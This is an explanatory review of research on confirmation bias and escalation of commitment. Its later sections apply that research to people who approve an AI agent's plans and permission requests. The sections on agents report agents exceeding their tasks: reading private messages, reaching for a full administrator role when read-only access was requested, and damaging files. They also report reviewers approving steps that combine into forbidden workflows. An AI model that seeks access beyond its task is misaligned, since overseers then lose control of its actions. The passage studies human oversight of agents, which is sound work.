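The evidence that people favor information consistent with their first choice is weaker than the evidence that they become less sensitive to new information in general, because the 2018 analysis left out the rounds without a choice. People may form a private opinion after the first half even if nobody asks for it, and that opinion alone could bias how they weigh the second half. The three papers also share most of their data, which come from about 30 people, so they are not three independent confirmations.

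### Confidence, and who controls the evidence

In *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, Rollwage and colleagues (2020) recorded people's brain activity during a visual task. When participants were highly confident in their first decision, their brains responded more strongly to later evidence that agreed with it, while the response to contrary evidence disappeared. The researchers expect social motives, such as wanting to appear consistent, to add to this bias in everyday decisions.

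In *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Metacognitive Processes in Sequential Decision-Making*, people's initial confidence predicted whether they changed their minds, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy and the strength of the evidence. Confident people were more likely to keep their correct answers but less likely than unconfident people to catch their mistakes. A manager who approved the third amendment because it looked obviously safe may therefore be the least likely to act on the test report.

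Choosing also affects which evidence people look at. In *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* (2022), people spent more of their search on the option they had already chosen, especially when they were confident, and were then more likely to keep a wrong answer. The effect disappeared when the experimenter decided what they saw. This appears to conflict with the number and motion tasks, in which the experimenters controlled all the evidence and still found a bias. The results may differ because a small change in the weight people give to evidence shows up in an estimate but will seldom be large enough to reverse a choice between two options.

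People who discount contrary evidence may still have taken it in. *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex* (2025) found no sign that the brain recorded evidence less precisely after a choice. The bias arose when people used the recorded evidence for their next judgement. A reviewer who has discounted a warning might still be able to use it if asked about it directly, though the study did not test this.

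In a conference abstract, *Decision-making induces information reduction*, Ghambaryan and colleagues (2026) found that when people chose among several options, their belief in the chosen one stayed the same but their beliefs about the rejected ones became more alike. A manager affected this way would not overrate the approved plan, but might no longer know which alternative was second best if the plan failed. When an external cue dictated the selection, people's belief in the selected option rose instead. This fits poorly with the idea from the low-ball experiments that people are most committed to choices they make freely.

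### When looking for confirmation reduces errors

*The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that favouring confirming evidence can be rational. In the model, a person chooses which evidence to gather to minimise the chance of a wrong conclusion. Someone who thinks two hypotheses are equally likely should pick an even-handed test. The more strongly they favour one, the more the best test is biased towards it.

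A simpler example works the same way. Suppose 90 of every 100 plans are safe, and a reviewer can use one of two tests. The even-handed test passes 80% of safe plans and catches 80% of unsafe ones. The lenient test passes 98% of safe plans but catches only half of the unsafe ones.

| Test | Safe plans rejected | Unsafe plans accepted | Total errors | Cost if accepting an unsafe plan is 10 times as bad |
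|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 18 | 2 | 20 | 38 |
| Lenient | 1.8 | 5 | 6.8 | 51.8 |

The lenient test makes far fewer errors because most plans are safe. With 50 safe plans and 50 unsafe ones, it would make 26 errors and the even-handed test would make 20. The case for the lenient test also assumes that all errors are equally bad. For the manager's fifth amendment, a needless refusal leaves three outdated lists on a server, while a mistaken approval could destroy the only good copy of the records. Because of that difference, the even-handed test is better here even for a reviewer who has good reason to trust the plan.

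### Choosing what to read after a preliminary decision

Older research on selective exposure, people's preference for information that supports their decisions, is closer to the work of reviewers, who usually read documents. Jonas, Schulz-Hardt, Frey and Thelen (2001), in *Confirmation Bias in Sequential Information Search After Preliminary Decisions*, asked students in Munich whether health insurance should cover alternative healing methods as well as traditional medicine. After making a preliminary decision, the students could request any of 16 one-page expert statements. Half of the statements supported the student's decision, and a two-sentence summary of each showed which side it took.

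Some students saw all 16 summaries at once. Others saw them in pairs (experiment 1, 36 students) or one at a time (experiment 2, 60 students).

| Experiment and presentation | Supporting statements requested | Conflicting statements requested | Supporting share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, all at once | 3.17 | 2.39 | 57% |
| 1, in pairs | 5.28 | 2.94 | 64% |
| 2, all at once | 3.37 | 2.33 | 59% |
| 2, one at a time | 5.57 | 2.80 | 67% |

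The surplus of supporting over conflicting statements was larger when the summaries arrived in sequence, by about 1.6 statements in the first experiment (95% confidence interval about 0 to 3.1) and 1.7 in the second (about 0.3 to 3.2). Students who saw the summaries in sequence requested slightly more conflicting statements than the others did and many more supporting ones, so they were not avoiding opposing views. The second experiment also varied whether students read each statement immediately or at the end, which made no detectable difference. Jonas and colleagues concluded from two further experiments that sequential presentation makes people concentrate on their decision, because they compare each item with it instead of with the other items. Test reports and amendments also tend to arrive one at a time.

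One of the published tests is wrong. The paper reports a significant preference for supporting statements (t = 3.91) in the second experiment's group that saw everything at once and read at the end. That group's reported mean and standard deviation give a t of about 1.3, which is not significant. The error does not affect the comparison between the two kinds of presentation.

The choice of topic is a bigger problem. Only nine of the 96 students wanted insurance to cover traditional medicine alone, so for nearly everyone the supporting statements favoured alternative healing. In the second experiment, the four students who wanted only traditional medicine covered, like the others, requested more statements for alternative healing than against it, even though these opposed their own decision. Four students are too few to prove much, but the case for alternative healing may simply have been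 more interesting to read.

The experiments also had no group that searched without deciding first, so they cannot show that the decision caused the preference for supporting information. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* helps fill this gap with three studies. People who already preferred an option but had not yet chosen it did not favour supporting information in their search, but they evaluated the information they found in favour of their preference, both before and after choosing. Deciding may therefore affect what people look for more than how they judge it. However, in the escalation experiments by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, people responsible for a failed decision searched no differently from people who had inherited it.

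The Munich group has replicated its main result. Jonas, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2001), in *Konfirmatorische Informationssuche bei simultaner vs. sequentieller Informationsvorgabe*, again found that people preferred supporting information more strongly when information was presented sequentially. Jonas, Traut-Mattausch and colleagues (2008), in *The Path or the Goal*, reported four more experiments on how the bias depends on whether people focus on their decision or on the information. These replications share researchers with the original study, so they are weaker evidence than independent replications would be.

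The bias may also fade during a search. Fischer, Lea and colleagues (2011) found in *The process of selective exposure* that it weakened as people kept looking, although the 2001 experiments had found no systematic change. If it does fade, a manager who reads only the first few documents after an approval will get a more one-sided picture than one who keeps reading.

*Sampling and processing of climate change information and disinformation* (2025), a preregistered study in three countries, found that people's prior beliefs only modestly influenced which source they chose. A one-unit increase in initial belief raised the odds of picking the pro-climate source by 14%, which would raise a 50% chance to 53%. The participants had opinions but had not made a decision, so the study cannot show how much a decision would add to this influence.

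### From seconds to days

A round of the motion task lasted about five seconds, while the manager's amendments arrive over two days. Some causes of the bias might not last that long. In the task, people's pupils widened more after a choice than after a plain button press, which is a sign of arousal. If brief arousal makes people less sensitive to new evidence, that effect will be over well before the next amendment. But a lasting belief that the plan is safe could have the same effect days later.

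Fang, Mao and colleagues, in *Sequential evidence accumulation is a resource-rational process*, describe an earlier experiment in which people gave more weight to the first visual sample after a short break in the series. A gap between amendments might similarly make the next piece of evidence stand out. The manager may also forget the reasons for the last approval during the gap, as the investor does in Baliga and Ely's model.

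The laboratory tasks also have a correct weighting, which a review lacks. The second eight numbers were independent of the first eight, so participants had no reason to distrust the second set if it surprised them. In a review, the same agent and the same database produce all the evidence. If 500 corrected addresses have passed inspection, the manager has some reason to suspect that an alarming report about five others contains a mistake. An observer could easily mistake this suspicion for a commitment effect, but a fresh reviewer would share it.

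The numbers and dots were also gone within seconds, so participants had to rely on memory. The manager, by contrast, can reopen the test report, check the five addresses against the original lists and ask a colleague about it. Doing so could correct an early misreading, if the manager thinks the report is worth a second look. However, the same bias can affect how people use a colleague's opinion. In *Confirmation bias in the utilization of others' opinion strength*, Kappes, Harvey and colleagues (2020) had people reconsider past decisions after learning what someone else thought. They found that people made less use of the strength of the other person's opinion when it contradicted their own.

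## Bank loans, new reviewers and other remedies that were tested

A manager who rereads a test report still relies on their own judgement to correct their bias. A company could instead give the decision to someone else or change the rules the manager works under. Researchers have tested several of these remedies in the laboratory, and bank records offer some evidence of how they work in practice.

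### Departing bankers and bad loans

The manager who approves a bank loan often has to decide later whether to admit that it has gone bad. Banks do this by making provisions, which means setting money aside for expected losses, and by writing off loans they no longer expect to recover.

*Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) studied 132 Californian banks over nine years. Turnover among senior managers predicted both loan-loss provisions and write-offs, but neither predicted turnover. New managers did not approve the old loans, so they have less to defend. We would expect this pattern from Staw's 1976 experiment, in which students gave less money to a failing division if someone else had chosen it.

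The direction of the link makes it unlikely that published losses caused the managers to leave. But a board may know about bad loans long before they appear in the accounts, and may dismiss managers because of them. Managers may also choose to leave. Chulkov (2024) describes how executives might conceal an error, keep funding it and leave before anyone sees the result. In both cases the hidden losses would cause the departure, and the successor would merely reveal them. A regulator's inspection or a change of owner could also bring in new managers and stricter accounting at the same time.

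Sarkar's *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* avoids most of these problems by using Indian banks whose chief executives left because they had reached retirement age, so poor performance could not have caused the departures. The new chief executives still increased provisions and reduced lending, which is stronger evidence that changing the chief executive affects how a bank treats its loans.

The rise in provisions under new chief executives does not show that the old ones were biased, because a new one can blame early losses on the predecessor and so has a reason to exaggerate them. Suppose a bank's loans will lose $20 million, the predecessor correctly set aside that amount, and the new chief executive raises it to $30 million. Profit this year looks $10 million worse than it should, the predecessor takes the blame, and the unused $10 million makes a later year look better. To find out who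 was right, a researcher would have to compare both executives' provisions with the loans' eventual losses.

### A review that lending officers could avoid

Some banks use rules to limit lending officers' escalating commitment to bad loans. In *Banking on Commitment* (2002), Gerry McNamara, Henry Moon and Philip Bromiley studied a rule that moved borrowers to closer review when their lending officer rated them as risky enough. The rule gave officers a reason not to report how bad their loans were. They were reluctant to give ratings that would trigger the review, even when a borrower's position had deteriorated.

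Suppose 20 of a bank's borrowers have become risky enough for review, but the officers report only 12. The review may work well for those 12, and anyone who studied only them would call it a success. The other eight, probably the ones the officers are most attached to, get no review. The bank also loses accurate ratings, which it needs for decisions such as how much to set aside for losses.

The manager with the customer records could avoid a second opinion in the same way. If the company sends only "high-risk" amendments to another reviewer and lets the manager decide which ones are high-risk, the manager can avoid sending the fifth amendment by calling it routine. A rule that depends on a plain fact, such as whether the amendment deletes anything, would be harder to avoid.

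### Giving the decision to a newcomer

In Burger and Petty's low-ball experiment, the effect disappeared when a different person asked. A company can more easily change the person who answers than the person who asks. Lee, Keil and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Goal Source in Escalation of Commitment*, tested this with 99 students and the dull task of circling every letter "a" in a passage.

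Some students set their own goal for the share of letters they would find in one minute. The experimenters gave others a goal that matched one set by a student in the first group. A third group did not do the task, and took over a goal that a predecessor had failed to reach. The students then decided how to divide two more minutes between the old goal and a new task with the letter "i". The results come from 31 matched trios in which nobody had reached the goal.

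| Where the goal came from | Average share of time given to the old goal | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Set by the student | 71% | 29 points |
| Assigned to the student | 60% | 33 points |
| Inherited from a predecessor | 51% | 15 points |

Students who had set the goal themselves spent about 21 percentage points more of their time on it than those who inherited it (95% confidence interval roughly 9 to 33, ignoring the matching). The other differences were not significant. In a second experiment with 109 students, Lee and colleagues tried to rule out feelings of responsibility as the explanation and again concluded that people with inherited goals were less likely to escalate.

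The newcomers were less committed, but they may not have judged any better. The letters students had already found still counted towards the old goal, so returning to it was often sensible. The newcomers' answers also clustered around an even split, as they might if the newcomers had no strong view. A company that wants the fifth amendment examined closely does not gain much from an indifferent reviewer.

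A newcomer can also start as committed as the person they replace. In the 2009 experiments by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, people who had not made the first decision but preferred the chosen course reinvested about as much as those who had made it. A company that picks the new reviewer from the plan's supporters should therefore expect little change.

The benefit of a handover may not last either. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022), in *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?*, ran two experiments to replicate and extend Staw's work. The first found no evidence that the effect was stable over time, and FORRT classifies the paper's outcome as mixed. One reason the benefit might fade is that a successor soon has their own decisions to defend. For example, a colleague who takes over at the fifth amendment and approves it has that approval to defend when reviewing the sixth.

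The evidence from teams is more encouraging. *The Effects Of Leadership Change On Team Escalation Of Commitment* (2018) reports two studies in which a new leader helped teams give up outdated plans. Roberto (2020) describes one of them in *Changes in Leadership, Reflection, and Reduced Commitment to Outdated Plans*. Teams of three students ran a simulated food truck and tried to find the best location and menu. If the result holds up, a company may not have to replace everyone who worked on a plan.

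Changing the reviewer can also affect the people who propose the plans. In an experiment on project budgets, new superiors were more sceptical than continuing ones when a project had gone over its first budget. But subordinates expected this and concentrated on getting the initial funding, so they understated their costs more at the start, and the overruns grew.

### Successors who feel close to their predecessors

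*Vicarious Entrapment* (Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky, 2009) argued that a successor who feels connected to the first decision-maker will want to justify that person's choice as if it were their own. The paper tested this with two stories. In one, based on Staw's, a predecessor had put $5 million into a division that then did badly, and participants divided another $10 million between that division and a rival. In the other, a predecessor had hired an employee who ran over budget and lost an important contract, and participants set the employee's pay rise and extra holiday.

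| Story | People | Connected group | Comparison group | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing division | 55 | Imagined the predecessor's thoughts and feelings | Tried to stay objective | 0.58 |
| Failing employee | 54 | Described the predecessor's typical day through his eyes | Described his day without that instruction | 0.59 |
| Failing division | 33 | Wrote about working with others | Wrote about working alone | 0.96 |

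The connected group invested more in all three experiments, including the last, where all participants were studying economics. But the groups were small, and the intervals for the first two effects range from just above zero to more than 1. If the true effect were 0.3, an experiment with 27 people per group would detect it only about one time in five, so three successes out of three would be surprising unless the effect is large or other attempts went unpublished.

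Another possible explanation for the results is that taking someone else's perspective makes people kinder in general, so they would be more generous to a struggling employee no matter who had hired him. Gunia and colleagues could have tested this by telling some participants that a different person had made the hire.

In the third experiment, Gunia and colleagues asked people how they felt about themselves after learning that the predecessor's choice had failed. On a five-point scale from very negative to very positive, the connected group averaged 3.00 and the other group averaged 3.67. This difference accounted for part of the effect on investment, which the researchers took as evidence of vicarious self-justification. However, 3.00 is the middle of the scale, so the connected group felt neutral about themselves on average, and it is not obvious that they had anything painful to justify.

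The published version of *Vicarious entrapment* has four experiments. Kellogg (2009), the business school where two of the researchers worked, reports that connected successors invested further even when it cost them money, and recommends giving such decisions to a complete outsider. The three experiments in the table suggest that a close successor is more committed than a distant one. They don't show whether a close successor is as committed as the original manager, because none of them included people who had made the first decision themselves. An outsider may also lack the knowledge to see why an amendment is dangerous. A competent colleague from another department who has never discussed the plan with the manager might be a reasonable compromise.

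### Judging how people decide

Some companies cannot spare a second reviewer, so researchers have also looked for ways to help the original one. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several remedies and found three to be the most effective:

- setting minimum targets in advance and changing course if the project misses them
- judging people by how they made the decision instead of by how it turned out
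- making a bad outcome less threatening to the person responsible.

The earlier example of the customer records illustrates the reasoning behind the second remedy. The work had a 30% chance of success, and the company would be $1,500 better off stopping. But if the manager's performance review depends only on whether the database works, the manager gains by continuing, because stopping guarantees a bad review and continuing leaves a 30% chance of a good one. If the company instead reviews whether the manager weighed the evidence properly, stopping can earn a good review too.

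Later tests have not reproduced the effect. Simonson and Staw had reported that escalation fell when people were judged on their decision process and rose when they were judged on the outcome. Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could and found neither change. They then ran a second experiment with more people and a stronger manipulation than the original, and again found no effect of either kind of accountability.

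FORRT's entry for *Deescalation strategies* lists this as a failed replication of the 1992 paper, but the two experiments tested only accountability, one of the three remedies. They don't show whether minimum targets or making failure less threatening would help. There is some separate evidence against making failure less threatening. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, 1989) tested similar advice and found partial support for separating responsibility for the two decisions, but none for reducing the risks that people face if they fail.

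Judging the process may still improve decisions in other ways. de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that process accountability produced better judgements than outcome accountability in simple tasks, where each piece of information adds something separately, but not in harder tasks, where the meaning of one piece depends on another. The fifth amendment is closer to the harder kind, because deleting the old lists is tolerable if the agent has worked only on a copy but dangerous if it has been changing the live database.

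### Deciding in advance when to stop

People who set a minimum target decide what counts as failure before they have a reason to excuse it. The manager might decide at the start that someone will check 100 randomly chosen corrected addresses, and that the work will stop if more than a certain number are wrong. The company then has to choose that number. The table compares three possible rules for an agent that gets an acceptable 1% of addresses wrong and one that gets an unacceptable 5% wrong.

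| Stop if the sample contains | Chance of stopping at a 1% error rate | Chance of stopping at a 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more wrong addresses | 63% | 99% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 88% |
| 6 or more | Less than 0.1% | 38% |

The strictest rule would end most acceptable projects, and the loosest would let most bad ones continue. Three wrong addresses is a sensible limit here, though the best choice depends on how serious each kind of mistake would be. Checking more addresses would reduce both kinds of mistake.

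In a project description for the DFG, Germany's research foundation, Stefan Schulz-Hardt criticizes research on escalation for seldom counting the good projects that a remedy would end. He points out that some projects succeed after early setbacks, that existing remedies could end them too soon, and that people sometimes give up too readily even without a remedy. This problem cannot show up in an experiment where stopping is always right, because even a remedy that made people stop at random would look helpful.

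Stopping too early may also affect later decisions. *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 302 innovation managers. Some experienced abandoning a project that turned out to be promising, and others experienced persisting with one that failed. Stopping too early made people expect to regret stopping again, and those who focus strongly on possible gains then persisted more with a failing project. Persisting too long had the opposite effect on people who worry less about avoiding losses. Both effects need replication because they depend on personality. But if a company's strict rule ends a good project, its managers may be more reluctant to stop the next one.

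A plan can also include a decision point without a numerical target. Economists call this a real option when the first payment buys the right, but not the obligation, to continue later. The manager could originally have planned to merge the lists in a copy, inspect 100 records, and then decide whether to go further. Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017), in *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, found that people who first assessed a project in this format later saw bad news as more negative and more important. They escalated less than people who had not been involved in the first assessment, which reverses the usual result. Boulding and colleagues concluded that a company using this format would do better to keep the same decision-maker.

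This result is attractive to a company because the person who knows the plan best can keep reviewing it. It also makes sense, since someone who has already thought about what would justify stopping is more likely to recognise it. However, it applies to plans that name the important event in advance. The manager with the customer records did not know on the first day that the agent would ask for an administrator's account.

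People can also plan how they will think. Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2017), in *Planning to deliberate thoroughly*, found that if-then plans to deliberate made people adjust their decisions more to new information. The manager might resolve, "If an amendment changes live data, then I will write down the case against it before I answer." This takes almost no effort and doesn't require the manager to foresee the particular request, but it still depends on the manager's willingness to take the exercise seriously.

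### Why persistence earns trust

Colleagues may think less of a manager who changes course, even when doing so is right. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) tested this in three preregistered experiments that recruited 3,888 people. The analysis covered the 2,620 who passed comprehension checks.

In the first experiment, 429 people read a story much like Arkes and Blumer's aircraft scenario, in which a chief executive either paid to finish an inferior product or cut the company's losses. Readers rated the executive who persisted as having more integrity (d = 0.41) and more goodwill towards others (d = 0.40). The difference in perceived ability was smaller (d = 0.18) and could be due to chance. These readers seem to have taken consistency mainly as a sign of good character, whereas Falk and Zimmermann had found that people take it as a sign of skill.

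They also rated the persistent chief executive as funnier (d = 0.29). Finishing a bad product doesn't show a sense of humour, so part of the effect probably comes from a general good impression.

The second experiment measured trust with money. Each of 602 people learned how another participant had decided in the same scenario, and could send that person any part of a small sum. The experimenters told them that whatever they sent would triple and that the recipient could return some of it. Participants sent an average of 60% of their money to someone who had persisted and 47% to someone who had stopped. The difference was about 13 percentage points (interval about 7 to 20). The often-quoted figure of 29% more money expresses this difference relative to the lower amount. The other participant was fictitious and the experimenters assigned the decision at random, so the decision must have caused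 the difference.

In the third experiment, 1,589 people made the decision themselves and then chose how much of the tripled money to give back. Those who persisted returned 35% and those who stopped returned 31%. A dollar sent to someone who persisted would therefore bring back about $1.05, compared with about 93 cents from someone who stopped. Trusting the persistent person more was correct, but the difference was far too small to show that stopping is a sign of bad character.

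These rewards could weaken several remedies. A company that promises not to punish a manager for abandoning a plan can't prevent colleagues from trusting the manager less. Holding people accountable for their reasoning may also fail if the people judging it admire persistence. Keeping the decision private would probably not help. In the third experiment, people were about as likely to persist whether or not the person sending the money could see their choice (odds ratio 1.05, interval 0.84 to 1.32). Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may have absorbed other people's standards so thoroughly that they apply them even when no one can see their choice.

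A new reviewer has less of this problem because they can reject the plan without going back on their own word. The original manager might avoid it by announcing at the start that they will stop if the plan misses its target, so that stopping would be consistent with what they said. Dorison and colleagues did not test this, since the chief executive in their scenario made no such announcement. They recommend that organisations give people credit for weighing costs and benefits at important decision points. This may not be easy, because participants with no stake in the product still preferred the executive who finished it.

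## People approving an AI agent's plan and its amendments

Nobody seems to have published an experiment comparing people who approved an AI agent's earlier steps with fresh reviewers of the same request, so the size of the commitment effect here is unknown. Studies from 2025 and 2026 do show how often people approve agents' requests, how this changes with experience, and how well people recognise requests they should refuse.

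### How approval changes with experience

People give AI agents more freedom with use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

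Anthropic suggests that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but people interrupt for many reasons. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), while 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Selection could also explain part of the trend, since people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

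*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes that AI agents had proposed to shared code. Over 11,429 reviews, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points as they gained experience, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period, so the reviewers had not just become more lenient in general.

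The paper attributes the rise to habituation, in which people gradually stop paying attention to something familiar. But trust earned by good work could produce similar figures, for example if teams learned which tasks an agent does well and stopped giving it the others. Smaller changes do not explain the rise, because the typical change did not shrink, but changes of the same size could still have contained fewer mistakes. Counting the faults later found in the approved code would help settle the question. If the rate of faults did not rise with approval, the reviewers' trust was probably justified.

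The paid testers in Anthropic's study blocked fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and its success rate did not depend on session length, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognise. However, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest, in which case selection would explain some of the decline.

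### Experiments with plans and permission requests

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether involvement in an agent's work makes people better judges of it. The study gave 248 people six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. For each task, the agent wrote a plan and then carried it out. About half of the participants could edit the plan before the agent started. In a separate split, about half checked each step and could correct it, while the agent ran automatically for the others.

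Three of the six plans were flawed. On average, nearly nine in ten people who could not edit the plans said they trusted a flawed one to produce the right result. Editing let about one person in ten complete a currency exchange that otherwise always failed, but it made several good plans worse. Checking each step helped most in the travel task, where the agent often chose the wrong itinerary. Success there rose from about 5% to about 22%.

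People who have edited a plan should feel more responsible for it, so they might judge its results more leniently. In a study by He and colleagues, people's trust in the results was about equally accurate whether or not they had edited the plan, at 64% to 66% excluding the tasks that editing had harmed. This is only weak evidence against a commitment effect, because extra leniency would make people wrong more often about bad results and right more often about good ones, and with roughly equal numbers of each, the two would largely cancel out. The agent also ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is much weaker than the models of 2026, so its mistakes were probably more frequent and easier to notice.

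Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, also varied what people did beforehand. 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages. One group decided on every action, and another decided only on those that an AI model did not allow automatically. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. The table covers the seven actions that went beyond the task.

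| Group | People | Approved when asked | Carried out in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided on every action | 34 | 96 of 238 (40%) | 96 of 238 (40%) |
| AI model screened actions first | 44 | 142 of 308 (46%) | 142 of 308 (46%) |
| Set rules first | 35 | 133 of 199 (67%) | 148 of 245 (60%) |

The people who set rules were asked only about actions they had marked "ask", so the 67% leaves out the strongest objectors, who had chosen "never". The last column counts every action, and the people who set rules still let through about 20 percentage points more than those who decided on everything (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). Selection at that stage therefore cannot explain most of the difference. However, Yan recruited some of the people who set rules later and without random assignment.

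Commitment is not an obvious explanation either, because someone who chooses "ask" has not approved anything yet. Perhaps setting rules made people feel protected, so they read the requests less carefully. The results from the group with AI screening do not fit another possible explanation, that people approve a certain share of requests whatever they contain. Seven of the ten requests this group saw went beyond the task, the highest share in any group, yet they approved fewer than half of those seven. All three groups reported feeling in control, so a manager's sense of control is a poor guide to how well they review requests.

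The manager's five amendments are dangerous mainly in combination. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested reviewers on problems of this kind in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks ordinary unless the reviewer knows where the file came from.

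Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about requests they should have refused. They used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
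| The same information, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing reviewers more information. Stating the combined consequence may have helped further, but the estimated reduction of 7.9 points has an interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with or without that statement.

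The volunteers had not approved the agent's earlier steps. Even with the full log, they approved 29 (36%) of the 80 requests that were unsafe because of earlier events. People can therefore approve a harmful series of changes without being committed to it, and a new reviewer would still need a screen that makes the danger clear.

### Telling commitment apart from other causes

Several other causes could make a reviewer approve too easily:

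- **Habituation and fatigue.** A habituated reviewer has stopped noticing familiar requests, while a tired one has run out of energy to examine them.
- **Earned trust.** The agent has done well so far, and the reviewer expects this to continue.
- **Deference to automation.** *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes automation bias, in which people accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. People are also more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own.
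- **Lack of time or knowledge.** The reviewer is in a hurry or cannot tell what the request would do.

There is some direct evidence about lack of knowledge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, they had approved a request that did not make its effects clear, such as one to run a script whose contents they could not see. (A few reports involved both problems.)

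Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle agents' requests. How closely people checked a request depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. Salerno and colleagues conclude that permission systems should not treat repeated approvals as evidence of a stable preference, because they may reflect only fatigue. By the same reasoning, the manager's four approvals do not show that the manager wants the agent to have more access.

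A researcher could separate the causes by giving four groups of reviewers the same fifth amendment and the same file. Beforehand, one group would have approved the earlier amendments, one would have watched someone else approve them, one would have approved the same number of unrelated requests, and one would have done nothing. The table shows which groups each cause should make too lenient and what should reduce that leniency.

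| Cause | Groups affected | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Earlier approvers only | A different reviewer |
| Habituation | Earlier approvers and people who approved unrelated requests | A request that looks unfamiliar |
| Fatigue | Earlier approvers and people who approved unrelated requests | A rest |
| Earned trust | Earlier approvers and people who watched | Evidence that some of the earlier work was faulty |
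| Deference to automation | All four | Judging the change before seeing the agent's recommendation |
| Lack of time or knowledge | All four | More time, or a plain statement of the consequences |

Some amendments would have to be harmful and others harmless. A committed reviewer might approve more of both, while a reviewer who has stopped reading would mainly lose the ability to tell them apart. Eye tracking could also show who had read the whole request. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a study that measured where people looked while programming with AI agents. The study included both obvious failures and ones the agent did not reveal, to see whether people would check the work without being prompted.

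Such an experiment would have to be large. If 60% of fresh reviewers and 70% of earlier approvers accept a harmful amendment, and each person makes one decision, the experiment needs about 360 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hossain and colleagues had 20 per group and Yan had 34 to 44, although each person made several decisions, which reduces the number of people needed. A company with many reviewers could collect this evidence during ordinary work by also sending a random share of amendments, with the full file, to a fresh reviewer and comparing the two decisions.

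### The manager's five decisions

The experiments on people apply more to some of the five amendments than to others. Suppose the manager chose the original plan, the same agent makes every request, and the requests arrive over two days.

When the agent asks for the billing records, the manager has approved only the plan, so they have little to be consistent with. The foot-in-the-door experiments are the closest match to this situation. The request continues the approved plan, which should strengthen the effect, but asking immediately after the approval could make the manager less likely to agree. Reading the records doesn't change them, so a reviewer who hadn't approved the plan might reasonably agree too.

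The request for the support team's email goes a little further in the same direction, like the telephone surveys that moved from personal questions to more sensitive ones. Compared with the last amendment, it adds one more source of customer details. But compared with the original plan, it is a large change, because the agent would now be reading private correspondence. The jar experiments would have been the best evidence on comparisons of this kind, but their result did not replicate. There is at least room for a commitment effect here, since only 35% of the people who decided on every action in Yan's experiment let the agent read private messages. (Their task did not require it, so the manager's fresh colleagues would probably agree more often.)

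The request to write to the live database is the one most like a low-ball offer. The same agent is asking again after a delay, which should strengthen the effect, but the size of the step should weaken it. A clear change in kind may also prompt a refusal, as seemed to happen in Milgram's experiments when the learner demanded to be released. The manager may therefore be quite likely to stop at this amendment if the request makes the change from a copy to live data obvious.

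Suppose the test report with the wrong addresses arrives before the agent asks for an administrator's account. The manager let the agent into the database, and so feels responsible for the bad news when deciding whether to grant the account. If the 2025 replication of Staw's experiment is a guide, the manager will become stricter after the report, but not as strict as a new reviewer would be. The experiments with numbers and moving dots suggest the same.

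People can also easily underestimate what an administrator's account allows. Anthropic describes how someone asked its agent to set up read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. The automated check flagged the mismatch. A manager who does not know what such a role can do would miss it, and so would a fresh reviewer who does not know either.

When the agent asks to delete the original lists, the work looks almost finished. This should add little to the commitment effect, because a fresh reviewer sees the same progress. The four earlier approvals affect only the manager, and in the poker experiment the effect seemed to grow as players made more investments. The manager also has to connect several steps to see why the deletion is dangerous. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, stating the combined consequence did not help with such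 chains of steps.

### What five approvals add up to

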